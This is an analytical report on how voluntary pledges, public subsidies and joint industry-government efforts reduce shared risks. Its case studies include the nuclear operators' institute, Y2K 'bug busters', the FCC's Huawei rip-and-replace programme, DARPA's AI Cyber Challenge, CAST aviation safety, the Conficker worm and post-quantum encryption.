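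Incentives persuaded many more firms to join, which can matter more than how much each firm cuts its emissions. A programme that cuts emissions by 5 percent among firms producing 90 percent of an industry's emissions reduces the total by 4.5 percent, while a 10 percent cut among firms producing 20 percent of emissions reduces it by only 2 percent.

Early gains may also fade. The most cooperative firms tend to join first and take the cheapest measures first. Morgenstern and Pizer thought that some members might just be acting a few years before everyone else. In that case, a three-year study will record a benefit that has disappeared by the sixth year.

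Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) described another review, in which Darnall and Sides combined nine evaluations published between 1999 and 2007. They found that voluntary programmes had disappointing results, apparently in part because their goals were weak. Darnall said that some companies took credit for joining without keeping to the goals, and that some companies that didn't join may have set themselves stricter goals.

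### Why nuclear operators may be an exception

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The institute sends experienced people, many of them from other operators, to inspect each member's plants. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with those of their peers, so a poor rating is embarrassing even if the public never hears of it. A poor rating can also raise a member's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account.

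The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant reinforces these pressures. The institute has twice shown the commission its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who published a detailed study of the institute in 1994, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, he judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

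Rees's case study of one industry cannot separate the effect of the institute's inspections from other causes of safer operation. Every American operator belonged to the institute, so he had no outsiders to compare them with. The commission was regulating the same plants throughout, and its rules could have made them safer. Operators' fear of another accident or their growing experience could also have done so.

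Conditions in the nuclear industry were also unusually favourable. It had far fewer firms than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator could win fewer customers by skimping on safety.

King and Lenox point out that chemical companies formed Responsible Care mainly to protect their common reputation. A trade association can do that by changing public opinion, even if its members don't change their emissions. Nuclear operators cared about public opinion too, but they could also lose a very expensive plant in an accident, and publicity could not have saved it.

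### A pledge for software makers

CISA began its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 with 68 makers of business software. CISA announced that they would work over the next year "to demonstrate measurable progress" towards seven goals. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* listed them:

- wider use of multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password
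- no default passwords
- fewer vulnerabilities of whole classes, such as those that one common programming mistake causes
- more customers who install security patches
- a published policy for people who want to report a flaw
- more detail in the company's public reports of its own flaws
- better records for customers who need to investigate an intrusion

The goals in CISA's pledge are more specific than the codes of Responsible Care, but companies can decide how to meet them. CISA lets a company show progress on a few products and publish a plan for the rest. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program* noted that the pledge was not legally binding. It was unclear whether signatories could choose which goals to pursue, and the agency could do little if they did. Britain had meanwhile passed a law against default passwords on smart devices.

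After six months, companies told The Record that they had made significant security improvements. Jack Cable, a CISA official who worked on the pledge, told The Record that it was helping companies make small improvements faster than before. He may be right, but he and the companies were describing their own organizations' work. CISA had decided not to remove signatories that fell behind, so customers could not treat a company's place on the list as evidence of progress.

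The pledge has continued to grow. CISA later counted more than 250 companies, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) reported 367 in June 2026, when the pledge was still voluntary and still had seven goals. Bright Defense, which sells security services, mainly advises buyers to ask signatories what they have changed since they signed. In late 2024, officials planned to also require signatories to give up some of the worst practices in software development, but there is little sign that the requirement was added.

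The one-year period for the first signatories of CISA's Secure by Design pledge ended in May 2025. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to companies' own accounts of their progress, with a notice that the agency does not endorse them. The agency does not seem to have published its own assessment of which companies met which goals, or any comparison with companies that never signed.

Outsiders could make part of that comparison by checking whether a new product comes with a default password, or whether its maker has a policy for reporting flaws. Counting published vulnerabilities would be less reliable. The pledge asks companies to report them more fully, so a company that kept its promise might look worse than one that hid its flaws. King and Lenox had a similar worry about chemical companies that reported their emissions more carefully than others.

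### What the stronger schemes have in common

The nuclear institute and the Danish agreements differ from Responsible Care and Secure by Design mainly in that someone other than the firm checks its performance, and the firm faces consequences if the result is bad. King and Lenox proposed that a scheme needs penalties from "informed outsiders". Trade associations make poor enforcers because their members are reluctant to punish one another and competition law often limits the penalties they can use. Regulators and independent inspectors can do the job, and journalists and campaigners can add pressure if they have reliable data.

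The evidence for this recipe is weaker than its popularity suggests. Nobody has randomly assigned inspectors to half the firms in a scheme and compared them with the other half. In the energy programmes, stronger incentives brought only slightly larger cuts, and Britain's agreements show that a firm can comply fully with a target that requires almost nothing. The difficulty of the target may matter as much as enforcement. By Segerson and Miceli's reasoning, firms will refuse a demanding target unless they expect something worse if they do.

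The studies may also underestimate the effect of threatened regulation, because a threatened law usually covers non-members as well as members. If both groups cut their pollution to prevent the law, the threat has worked, but comparing the two groups will show no effect of membership. To measure the threat's effect, researchers would have to compare industries or states where a law seemed likely with similar ones where it did not.

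### The case for asking anyway

Supporters of pledges argue, with good reason, that pledges spread knowledge, an effect these studies largely miss. The EPA set up a clearing house with advice on preventing pollution, open to both members and non-members. Bi and Khanna found that plants that adopted pollution-prevention techniques for the 33/50 chemicals reduced their releases, whether or not they had joined the program. Comparing members with non-members leaves out any benefit that both groups share.

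Pledges can also give a government experience of a problem before it writes a rule. Morgenstern and Pizer thought pledges made sense when a law was premature, lacked political support or would take a long time to pass. Agencies learn how an unfamiliar industry works, and firms find out which measures are practical. But Morgenstern and Pizer saw no solid evidence that voluntary action could produce fundamental improvements, and they found it hard to justify where a government wanted large changes.

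Critics reply that a pledge can delay the rule it is supposed to prepare for. In Segerson and Miceli's model, firms sign to avoid a law. A few early cuts in pollution may persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary, and the firms that did least then benefit as much as the rest.

A government can reduce this danger by requiring firms to report their results, even if it leaves the improvements voluntary. Researchers could test 33/50 and Responsible Care only because federal law required both members and non-members to report their chemical releases in the same form. When the EPA later had to set standards for those chemicals, it had years of figures on what plants could achieve. By contrast, software companies that signed the Secure by Design pledge write their own progress reports, and companies that have not signed do not have to report at all.

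## When does public money reduce a shared risk?

A firm that signs a pledge still pays for its own repairs. If a repair costs more than the firm expects to gain from it, the government can pay part of the bill. In the two-firm model, a subsidy works only if it covers the whole difference between the cost and the expected gain. Governments also spend money to address obstacles other than the cost of repair.

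| Use of money | Obstacle it can remove | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for training or advice | Firms lack the skill to find or fix the fault | Firms that see no danger do not apply |
| Reimbursement of repairs | The repair costs a firm more than it gains | The fund is too small |
| Prizes and research funding for shared tools | A toolmaker cannot charge everyone who benefits | Few people use the tool afterwards |
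| Guaranteed purchase | No ordinary market would pay for the product | The supplier cannot make it |

Public money can pay for work that firms would have done anyway. Suppose 1,000 firms have a fault that costs £1,000 to repair. Without help, 600 would repair it, and an offer to pay the full cost persuades another 200. The government then spends £800,000 and gets 200 extra repairs, at £4,000 each. It would rather pay only those 200 firms, but it usually can't tell which they are.

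The prospect of a subsidy can delay repairs too. If a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that a grant will cover its £1,000 repair next year, waiting saves it £500 on average. It will therefore wait unless another year with the fault would cost it more than that. The government can remove this reason to wait by promising to refund repairs made before the scheme opens, but it then pays for even more repairs that firms would have made without a subsidy.

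### Britain's bug busters

In March 1998 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, announced that the government would help small firms train 20,000 "bug busters" to deal with Y2K, with grants of up to £1,300 each. Reports of the launch, including Accountancy Age's *Who you gonna call, Bug Busters?* and one by Baty, put the budget at £30 million. But ministers told Parliament in May 1998 that it was £26 million (Hansard, 1998), and they gave the same figure in March 1999, as did the UK Government's final account. That is also exactly the cost of 20,000 grants of £1,300, so £26 million was almost certainly the real budget. The £30 million figure probably came from the launch itself, because the parts of Blair's £97 million Y2K package only add up to that total if these grants are counted as £30 million.

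The scheme started very slowly. In September Brown (1998), in *2000 Bug `army' needs conscripts*, reported that it had trained just 26 people. The department in charge replied that it had really only got going in July and that many small firms had been on holiday in August. Later figures come from ministers' answers to Parliament and the government's final account:

| Date | People who had completed the training |
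|---|---|
| 18 September 1998 | 26 |
| 16 October 1998 | 194 |
| 27 November 1998 (England only) | 947 |
| Early February 1999 | 7,209 |
| 5 March 1999 | 22,376 |
| End of programme | over 44,000 |

Hansard records that in October George Mudie, the minister responsible, gave several reasons for the delay. Officials had needed time to design courses and accredit 160 training providers. Some small employers did not appreciate the threat, and others worried about the cost of training. The government, which had been charging firms a nominal rate, now made the courses free. It also let computer consultancies claim grants for trainees they took on to work with employers. It began an advertising campaign that cost £1 million, according to Tes' *No one wants to call bug busters*.

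According to Hansard, the scheme had spent £551,000 in England by late November, after eight months, but only £66,000 of it on training. Most of the rest had gone on developing courses and administration, and few firms were using the scheme. Payments to training providers lagged behind the courses, so the proportion spent on training would have risen later.

Price was probably not the main obstacle. A month after the minister announced free courses, fewer than 1,000 people in England had completed one. Even a free course took an employee away from work for two days, which is a real loss for a firm with ten staff. The large rise came in February 1999, when the deadline was closer and the advertisements had been running for months. Firms may also have hurried because the free places were limited. In March, the minister said that a course would cost about £750 per trainee once the free programme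 ended (Hansard, 1999). These changes all came within a few months, so the figures don't show how much each one mattered.

Employers who held off in the summer of 1998 did better than those who signed up promptly, because they got the same course free. Only 194 people had been trained by mid-October, so few firms can have lost out, but a government that often improves its offers after firms have signed up will teach them to wait.

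The scheme easily beat its target for trainees. Times Higher Education reported that Mudie added 10,000 places when the first 20,000 were nearly full. If the programme spent exactly its £26 million budget, training cost about £590 per person. The number of faults the trainees repaired is unknown.

Surveys show that small firms made progress. According to the National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999), 73 percent of businesses with 10 to 249 employees were on track in August 1999, up from 65 percent in June. The UK Government put the figure at 86 percent by October. But there were about 250,000 businesses of that size, so at one trainee per firm, the scheme would have reached at most 18 percent of them. Some trainees worked for consultancies and may have helped many firms, while others may have gone back to firms whose computers were fine. Nobody seems to have compared firms that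 sent someone on a course with similar firms that did not.

The government may also have oversold the training. A spokesman told Tes that, according to specialists, at least 10 percent of small businesses without a trained employee faced liquidation. But in January 2000, small businesses that had done nothing to prepare reopened with few problems. Some employers who turned down the course in 1998 apparently judged their risk better than the department did.

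Restricting the grants to small firms was sensible because it kept the government from paying for repairs that large companies were already making. The supermarket chain Sainsbury's, for example, had been preparing since 1995 and spent over £55 million, more than twice the budget for bug busters, according to the National Audit Office.

### Replacing Chinese equipment in American networks

Many small American telephone and internet companies had built their networks with equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Congress decided in a 2019 law that this equipment threatened national security. Lawmakers feared that China could use it for espionage, which Huawei and ZTE have denied (Neenan, 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*). A rural carrier would gain little from replacing equipment that still worked, since spying would mostly harm other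 people. The law therefore had the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, reimburse carriers for the reasonable costs of removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment.

Congress provided $1.9 billion for the FCC's reimbursement program in 2020. The FCC approved cost estimates totaling $4.98 billion, $3.08 billion more than Congress had provided, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). In 2022 the FCC divided the available money by allotting each recipient 39.5 percent of its approved costs.

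Equal shares suit this kind of repair badly, even though they look fair. A carrier that replaces two fifths of its equipment still has many of the parts that worried Congress. The FCC could have used the same money to pay the full cost of about two fifths of the work. Some networks would then have been finished years earlier, but the other carriers would have received nothing. Carriers repeatedly told the FCC that they could not complete the work without more money, and the FCC kept extending their deadlines. The carriers also had a good reason to wait, because Congress might still pay the rest.

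In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC borrowed the full amount in March 2025 and raised the allocations of carriers with up to two million customers to 100 percent of their approved costs. It gave the remainder to Level 3, a company it had earlier turned down for lack of funds. That covered just under 30 percent of Level 3's approved costs. In September 2026, the FCC repaid the loan with proceeds from an auction of radio frequencies that had raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026).

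The new money came with a deadline, which for most carriers was 8 May 2026. By 15 June, carriers had certified that all the listed equipment was gone in 53 of 126 projects. The FCC had completed its final paperwork for 12 of these. By late May it had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, less than a third of the approved cost estimates.

It is hard to tell how much the pace had picked up. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compared the 53 completed projects with 13 in the FCC's December 2025 report. But in May the same outlet had described those 13 as carriers that had started the closing paperwork, and the comparable number for June is 22.

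Money was not the only obstacle. On 1 May the FCC gave 26 companies more time, and Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reports their reasons. Half cited shortages of supplies such as steel, antennas and routers. Seven were waiting for permits, often on federal or tribal land, and three blamed the weather. One operator in Alaska had to bring materials in by barge and then fly them to the sites by helicopter. The FCC said it expected no further extensions to be necessary. It has since granted more, including one that runs to March 2027, and in October it approved another 14, according to Mathur-Ashton's *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions* (2026).

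To avoid paying too much, FCC reviewers check carriers' invoices against a catalogue of typical prices. They also compare what the new equipment can do with what the old equipment did, which makes it harder for a carrier to charge the public for an upgrade. These checks would not catch a carrier that had been about to replace its old equipment anyway. The checks also slow the work down, and a few of the carriers that asked for more time in May said the FCC had held back payments during audits.

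Paying to remove equipment does not prove that it is gone. A Utah broadband provider admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old Huawei equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

The effect of the money on the removals is hard to isolate, because no similar group of carriers went without it and full funding arrived together with a firm deadline and the threat of penalties. But many small carriers seem unlikely to have removed working equipment at their own expense. The case that the subsidy made a difference is therefore stronger here than for the bug busters, whose employers had at least some reason of their own to act.

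### Prizes for tools that anyone can use

A government can pay for a tool that makes repairs cheaper for everyone, instead of paying each firm to repair its own systems. Companies invest too little in such tools when they cannot charge most of the people who benefit. Governments fund research on AI alignment partly for this reason. If a government offers a prize for the tool, it also does not have to guess which team will succeed.

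DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The prizes totaled $29.5 million. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. The winner, Team Atlanta, received $4 million, and the second- and third-place teams received $3 million and $1.5 million.

To score the teams, DARPA planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs, the same kind of free software as Log4j. The judges therefore had a list of faults to look for, which Y2K officials never had. The teams' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced repairs for 11 of them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

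That price is low enough for a volunteer project with a small grant, but it leaves out the cost of developing the systems. The $29.5 million in public money works out to about $1.6 million for each of the 18 real flaws. The contest was worth the money only if people keep using the tools.

DARPA planned for this by requiring the finalists to publish their systems for anyone to use. Four teams did so straight away, and DARPA offered a further $1.4 million to teams that helped apply the technology to software that critical infrastructure depends on. But publication does not ensure use, because someone has to run the system on each program, decide whether its findings are genuine and test the proposed repair. Volunteers like those who maintained Log4j may not have time to work through a long list of machine-made findings. Firms then have to install the corrected version.

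Some of this progress would have happened without the prize. Google was building a similar system, Big Sleep, and announced in November 2024 that it had found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. But Google said it had chosen SQLite because Team Atlanta had found a flaw there during the contest's semi-final. The contest therefore influenced at least one company that was not competing for the money, and a count of the finalists' repairs would not include this effect.

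### Buying vaccines before they exist

Hardly anyone but a government would buy millions of doses of anthrax vaccine, so a company developing one needs to know that the government will pay. In 2004, three years after letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, Congress set up Project BioShield with $5.6 billion to buy medicines against biological and similar attacks. That November, the US health department agreed to buy 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small Californian company, for $877.5 million.

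The department would pay VaxGen only when it delivered the vaccine, and the first 25 million doses were due within two years. VaxGen missed an important deadline after regulators blocked a planned trial because they were worried about the vaccine's stability. The department cancelled the contract in December 2006.

GAO reviewed the failure in 2007 and found that the department had signed the contract before the vaccine was far enough along, that VaxGen had taken unrealistic risks in accepting the terms, and that the parties had not clearly understood what the vaccine would have to do. VaxGen also had few other ways to raise money if development cost more than it expected. The guarantee had removed the risk that nobody would buy the vaccine, but VaxGen still had to pay to develop it.

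Because the contract paid only on delivery, the government kept most of its money, but it lost about two years and had no second supplier of a new vaccine. In the month the contract was cancelled, Congress passed a law that created an agency to fund the development of such products and allowed payments for milestones reached before delivery.

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government started in May 2020 to obtain Covid-19 vaccines, spread its money much more widely. It backed six vaccine candidates using several technologies. For most of them it paid for development as well as doses, and it paid companies to start large-scale production while trials were still running. This would make doses available months sooner if a trial succeeded, but the government would have to throw away what it had bought if the trial failed.

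Backing several candidates makes it much more likely that at least one succeeds. If each has a 40 percent chance of success and the chances are independent, a single candidate fails 60 percent of the time, but all six fail less than 5 percent of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). The real gain was smaller for the six COVID-19 vaccines the American government backed, because they all targeted the same viral protein and could have failed for the same reason. Regulators authorised two of them in December 2020 and a third in February 2021. Another company announced a long delay in December 2020, and AstraZeneca's vaccine never received American authorisation.

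The contrast with BioShield suggests that a government should pay for development and back more than one supplier. However, Pfizer's vaccine was the first to be authorised, and Pfizer took no American money for development. The government promised the company $1.95 billion for 100 million doses and, as with VaxGen, would pay only for doses it received. A guaranteed purchase was enough for Pfizer because, unlike VaxGen, it was large enough to pay for its own trials and had a German partner with government support.

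The two programmes also faced very different tasks. Covid-19 was spreading so fast that trials could show within months whether a vaccine worked, but researchers cannot ethically expose people to anthrax to test a vaccine. Governments and patients everywhere wanted a Covid-19 vaccine, so companies would have developed some without Warp Speed. The main effect of the American money was therefore probably earlier production. How much earlier is uncertain, because no comparable country with the same companies went without such a programme.

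### How firmly the cases show that money helped

Public money appears to help most when the recipient has no good reason of its own to do the work. The best examples are the rural carriers and the anthrax vaccine. Sainsbury's, by contrast, would have repaired its tills whatever the government did. The evidence for the carriers is a reasonable inference from their incentives, and the evidence for anthrax is even weaker because the one contract described here produced no vaccine.

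The American telecommunications programme gives the clearest evidence about underfunding, because it first paid 39.5 percent of carriers' costs and later paid the same carriers in full. However, the increase coincided with a new deadline, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, and more than half the projects were still unfinished a month after that deadline. Many carriers seem to have needed full payment, but it did not solve their problems in getting steel and permits.

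There is strong evidence that the prize's tools worked on flaws whose location the judges knew, but much weaker evidence about how many firms are safer as a result. The bug busters figures firmly show that people took the courses, but provide almost no evidence about whether the courses led to useful repairs.

The FCC could have run a much better test during the 2022 funding shortage by drawing lots to decide which small carriers to pay in full first, while the others waited for Congress.

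## How do governments and firms carry out a repair together?

Repairing a shared fault usually takes work from several organisations in turn, and the repair can stop at any of them. American carriers replacing Chinese equipment, for example, needed steel and permits from others as well as money.

| Stage | Who can do it | Why it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault | Researchers, manufacturers, users | Each firm sees too few failures to notice a pattern |
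| Sharing it in confidence | Industry bodies, emergency response teams | Firms fear lawsuits, leaks and bad publicity |
| Agreeing on priorities | A group with data from many firms | Each member prefers the measure that costs it least |
| Making a fix | Usually only whoever maintains the product | The maintainer has no time or has gone out of business |
| Deploying the fix | Each owner of a faulty system | Owners do not know, cannot do it or gain too little |
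| Checking deployment | Inspectors, or outsiders who can scan systems | Nobody has the job, or owners refuse access |

The success rates of these stages multiply. Suppose detection, sharing, agreement and the fix each succeed for 90 percent of the faulty systems that reach that stage, and owners then deploy the fix on 30 percent of the rest. About 20 percent of the faulty systems end up safe (0.9⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.20). Perfecting the first four stages would raise that to 30 percent, while doubling the deployment rate would raise it to 39 percent. A group that already finds most faults may therefore achieve little by finding more.

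### Airlines and their regulator

In 1996 two American airliners crashed within ten weeks of each other, killing 340 people. The White House then set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). In February 1997 the commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) took on that goal the same year. Its members included Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline associations, pilots' unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. In slides on the website of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the team said it relied on voluntary commitments, made decisions by consensus and used data to manage risk.

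CAST's analysts listed what had gone wrong in each accident they studied and what might have prevented it. They rated each possible measure on how well it would work, how confident they were in that rating, and how often the problem was likely to recur. The team then compared the expected fall in risk with the cost and put the most promising measures into a plan, which CAST's members carried out.

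Suppose, using invented figures, that crashes into hillsides account for 25 percent of the risk of dying on a flight, and that a warning device would prevent 80 percent of them. Fitting the device to every aircraft would cut the total risk by 20 percent, while fitting it only to the aircraft used for half of all flights would cut it by 10 percent. A training course that prevents 40 percent of the accidents that account for another 10 percent of the risk would cut the total by 4 percent. The device would reduce risk five times as much as the course if every aircraft had it, but if it also costs twenty times as much, the team might start with the course.

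The team had to track adoption because, by the same arithmetic, a measure that nobody has installed does not reduce the risk, however well it scored. According to ICAO, CAST aimed to monitor whether the measures its members had adopted were working, and to change them if they were not.

The FAA reported in *Out Front on Airline Safety* that the fatality risk on American commercial flights fell 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. It credited CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and the US road safety agency, NHTSA (2016), used almost the same words. Neither agency estimated how much of the fall was due to CAST.

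It would be hard to separate the effect of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) from other causes of safer flying. In 2000, for example, the FAA ordered airlines to fit, by 2005, devices that warn pilots of high ground ahead. CAST also promoted these devices, some airlines had begun installing them before the order, and new aircraft increasingly came with them. All of these led to the same improvement in aircraft. There was no group of similar American airlines outside the programme to compare with, and CAST encouraged foreign airlines to adopt its measures, so a comparison with Europe would not isolate its effect either.

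Fatal crashes are also so rare that one or two can change the rate a great deal. Governments tend to start safety programmes after unusually bad years, so the next years are likely to be better even if the programme has no effect. The commission's goal was also about the rate of fatal accidents, whereas the 83 percent refers to fatality risk, which gives more weight to a crash that kills everyone on board than to one that kills a single passenger.

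CAST probably contributed, because several of its measures dealt directly with kinds of crash that later almost disappeared. A stronger test would compare types of accident the team tackled early with types it left until later, using the dates when each airline adopted each measure.

Conditions in aviation were unusually good for a joint repair. Investigators publish a detailed account of every fatal airline crash, so companies cannot hide the worst failures. Pilots and mechanics also report their own mistakes through voluntary schemes, under which the FAA generally does not punish honest errors. Above all, the companies that chose the measures also owned, built or flew the aircraft, so they could carry out what they had agreed. An airline that skipped a measure risked losing its own aircraft and passengers.

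CAST later aimed to halve the remaining fatality risk between 2010 and 2025. Few crashes were left to study, so it relied more on signs of danger in everyday flights. The older government and industry teams have since moved into a new US Aviation Safety Team, according to SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*.

### The Conficker worm

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, that spread through a flaw in Windows. The people who fought it did not own the computers that needed repair. Microsoft released a fix on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared, but in January 2009 a security firm estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still did not have the fix. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, adds that millions of pirated copies of Windows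 could not get it.

Each day, machines infected with the Conficker worm generated a list of 250 internet domain names and checked those domains for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of the names to take control of millions of machines. But researchers who had reverse-engineered the worm could work out the same list in advance, so defenders could register the names first. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the companies that run domain registries formed the Conficker Working Group to do this, with help from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system.

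This defence had to be nearly perfect, because even with a 99.9 percent chance of blocking each name, the group would leave at least one of the 250 open on about 22 percent of days (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰). In March 2009 the group missed a few names, and the author used them to move infected machines to a new version. From 1 April that version generated 50,000 names a day under the national domains of over 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade those countries' registries to cooperate, and on 1 April it blocked every name.

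The list sometimes included domain names that companies were using. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, which changed its settings before 13 March, when millions of infected machines would have tried to contact its website.

Fourteen of the 15 members that the Rendon Group interviewed thought the effort had succeeded, at least with qualifications, in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. This is plausible but can't be confirmed, because nobody knows what the worm's author (possibly more than one person) intended. The author may have wanted only to make money, or may have been scared off by the publicity and Microsoft's $250,000 reward. The worm's new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, which the group could not block. On 8 April the author used this route to install fake security software for a month, and then sent nothing more.

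At least five million computers were still infected when the study was written in 2010. Members called the cleanup an "absolute failure" or said they had made little progress. Some thought it had never been realistic. Others wished they had started earlier and contacted internet providers more systematically, rather than mostly through personal acquaintances. One member pointed out that a company could earn money by cleaning up one provider's customers but not the whole internet, and suggested that government or industry might fund the larger cleanup.

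The group's members thought poorly of the US government's role. One described it as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Most of those who commented said they gave officials information and got none back. Yet the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security were themselves members, according to Route Fifty (2011), and the government funded research at the institute SRI that helped to analyze the worm. The study's account of the government comes from interviews with group members, so officials had little chance to give their side. Members disagreed about what the government should have done, and some believed private firms were better able to run the effort.

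Several of their suggestions would have cost little. They wanted an official channel for warning the government, because they had relied on knowing the right person. A few thought that two or three paid staff might have caught some of the mistakes made by volunteers with full-time jobs. Volunteers also got tired. Some national registries later stopped blocking names for the newest version because of the cost and doubts about whether their own laws allowed it.

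### What firms will tell one another

The Conficker group depended on people who already trusted each other, and it left out some useful researchers because nobody had invited them. The US government had tried to create more regular channels a decade earlier. In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure, which encouraged industry to set up a centre for pooling reports of threats and faults. Each industry preferred to have its own. Banks opened an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) in 1999, and electricity companies, hospitals, airlines and others later opened theirs.

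Members of an ISAC mostly share what helps another firm recognise an attack, such as the network addresses it came from, a sample of a malicious file or the wording of a fraudulent email. They may also share what stopped it. They are much less willing to reveal that they were the victim, what the attacker took, or which of their systems still have the flaw. Sharing an attacker's address does a firm almost no harm, but a list of its unrepaired systems could help a thief, a competitor or a plaintiff. ISACs are therefore better suited to detecting attacks than to checking that members have deployed a fix.

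The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (separate from the agency CISA, which has the same initials) gives firms legal protection when they share technical information about threats and defences. *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (Perkins Coie, 2025) lists the main protections. Firms can exchange this information without breaking competition law, and they are protected from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems for security. The public cannot obtain what firms share through freedom of information laws. A firm does not lose its trade secrets or legal privilege by sharing, and the Act limits what federal agencies may do with the information. Like the Y2K disclosure law of 1998, the Act protects firms for what they share, but not for faulty products.

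Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the federal government shut down. Congress restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, when it lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February President Trump signed an extension to 30 September, which also covered the earlier gap, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Congress has since extended the Act to 11 December 2026.

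A longer renewal has wide support but has stalled in the Senate. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035, and 35 business associations asked Congress in November to keep that provision. A Senate vote to begin debating its own version failed in July, and the debate has still not begun, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has held up renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

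Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the Act's first lapse seemed to have had little effect on how much information firms shared. Firms may be willing to share without the Act's protection, or they may have expected Congress to restore the Act and cover the gap, as it did. A short lapse is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the Act ended for good. A count of reports to each ISAC before, during and after the lapse would be better evidence than impressions.

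The Act does not cover the meetings where firms advise officials on what to repair first. American law normally requires groups that advise the government in this way to meet in public and publish their papers, which would deter companies from discussing their weaknesses. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council exempted these meetings. The Department of Homeland Security closed the council in March 2025, and officials were still preparing a replacement in early 2026. Firms could still send technical data to the government, but they had lost the usual legal protection for agreeing on priorities with it.

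### A fault inside other products

With Conficker, the owner of a computer could install Microsoft's fix directly. Log4j was harder to repair because most owners had never installed it themselves. Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling program that contains another company's reporting module, and that module uses Log4j. The hospital has to wait for the module's maker to adopt the fixed version of Log4j and then for the scheduling company to adopt the new module. If each step takes 30 days, the hospital gets the fix two months after it is released. If either company has closed, the hospital may never get it.

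The volunteers who maintained Log4j quickly released a fix in December 2021, just over two weeks after an Alibaba engineer reported the flaw. They released several more versions that month because the first left some attacks possible. Every firm further along the supply chain had to start again with each new version.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that software come with a list of its components. The list would let the hospital find out in minutes whether it was at risk, although it would still depend on its suppliers for the repair. The board also found that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had feared, but it could not say how much less because no authority collected reliable figures on attacks.

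In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were then studying how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. No other official body had the specific job of reviewing how a joint repair had gone.

### Encryption that a future computer could break

Governments are now organising a repair for a failure that may be many years away. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody knows when such a machine will exist, but an attacker can copy encrypted messages today and read them once it is built, so some of the harm may already have begun.

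The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data has to stay secret, *y* the number of years that it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone has the machine. An organisation is already late if

*x* + *y* > *z*

If a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years, replacing its encryption takes 8 years, and the machine that can break the old encryption arrives in 15, the last records encrypted the old way will be readable 13 years too soon. On the same timeline, a shop that must protect a card payment for only 3 years can wait 4 years before starting the replacement.

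Officials have set dates anyway. In 2022 the White House told federal agencies to aim for 2035. The US standards institute, NIST, published the first three replacement standards in August 2024, and that November it proposed discouraging common older methods after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations to identify by 2028 what they need to replace, do the most important work by 2031 and finish by 2035.

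These dates can help with coordination, because both ends of a connection must support the new method before either is safer. A bank that knows when its suppliers will switch can plan its own work around that schedule. Large technology companies can also do some of the repair for everyone else. Google, for instance, has turned on a new method in its Chrome browser, so Chrome users are protected automatically when they visit a site that supports it.

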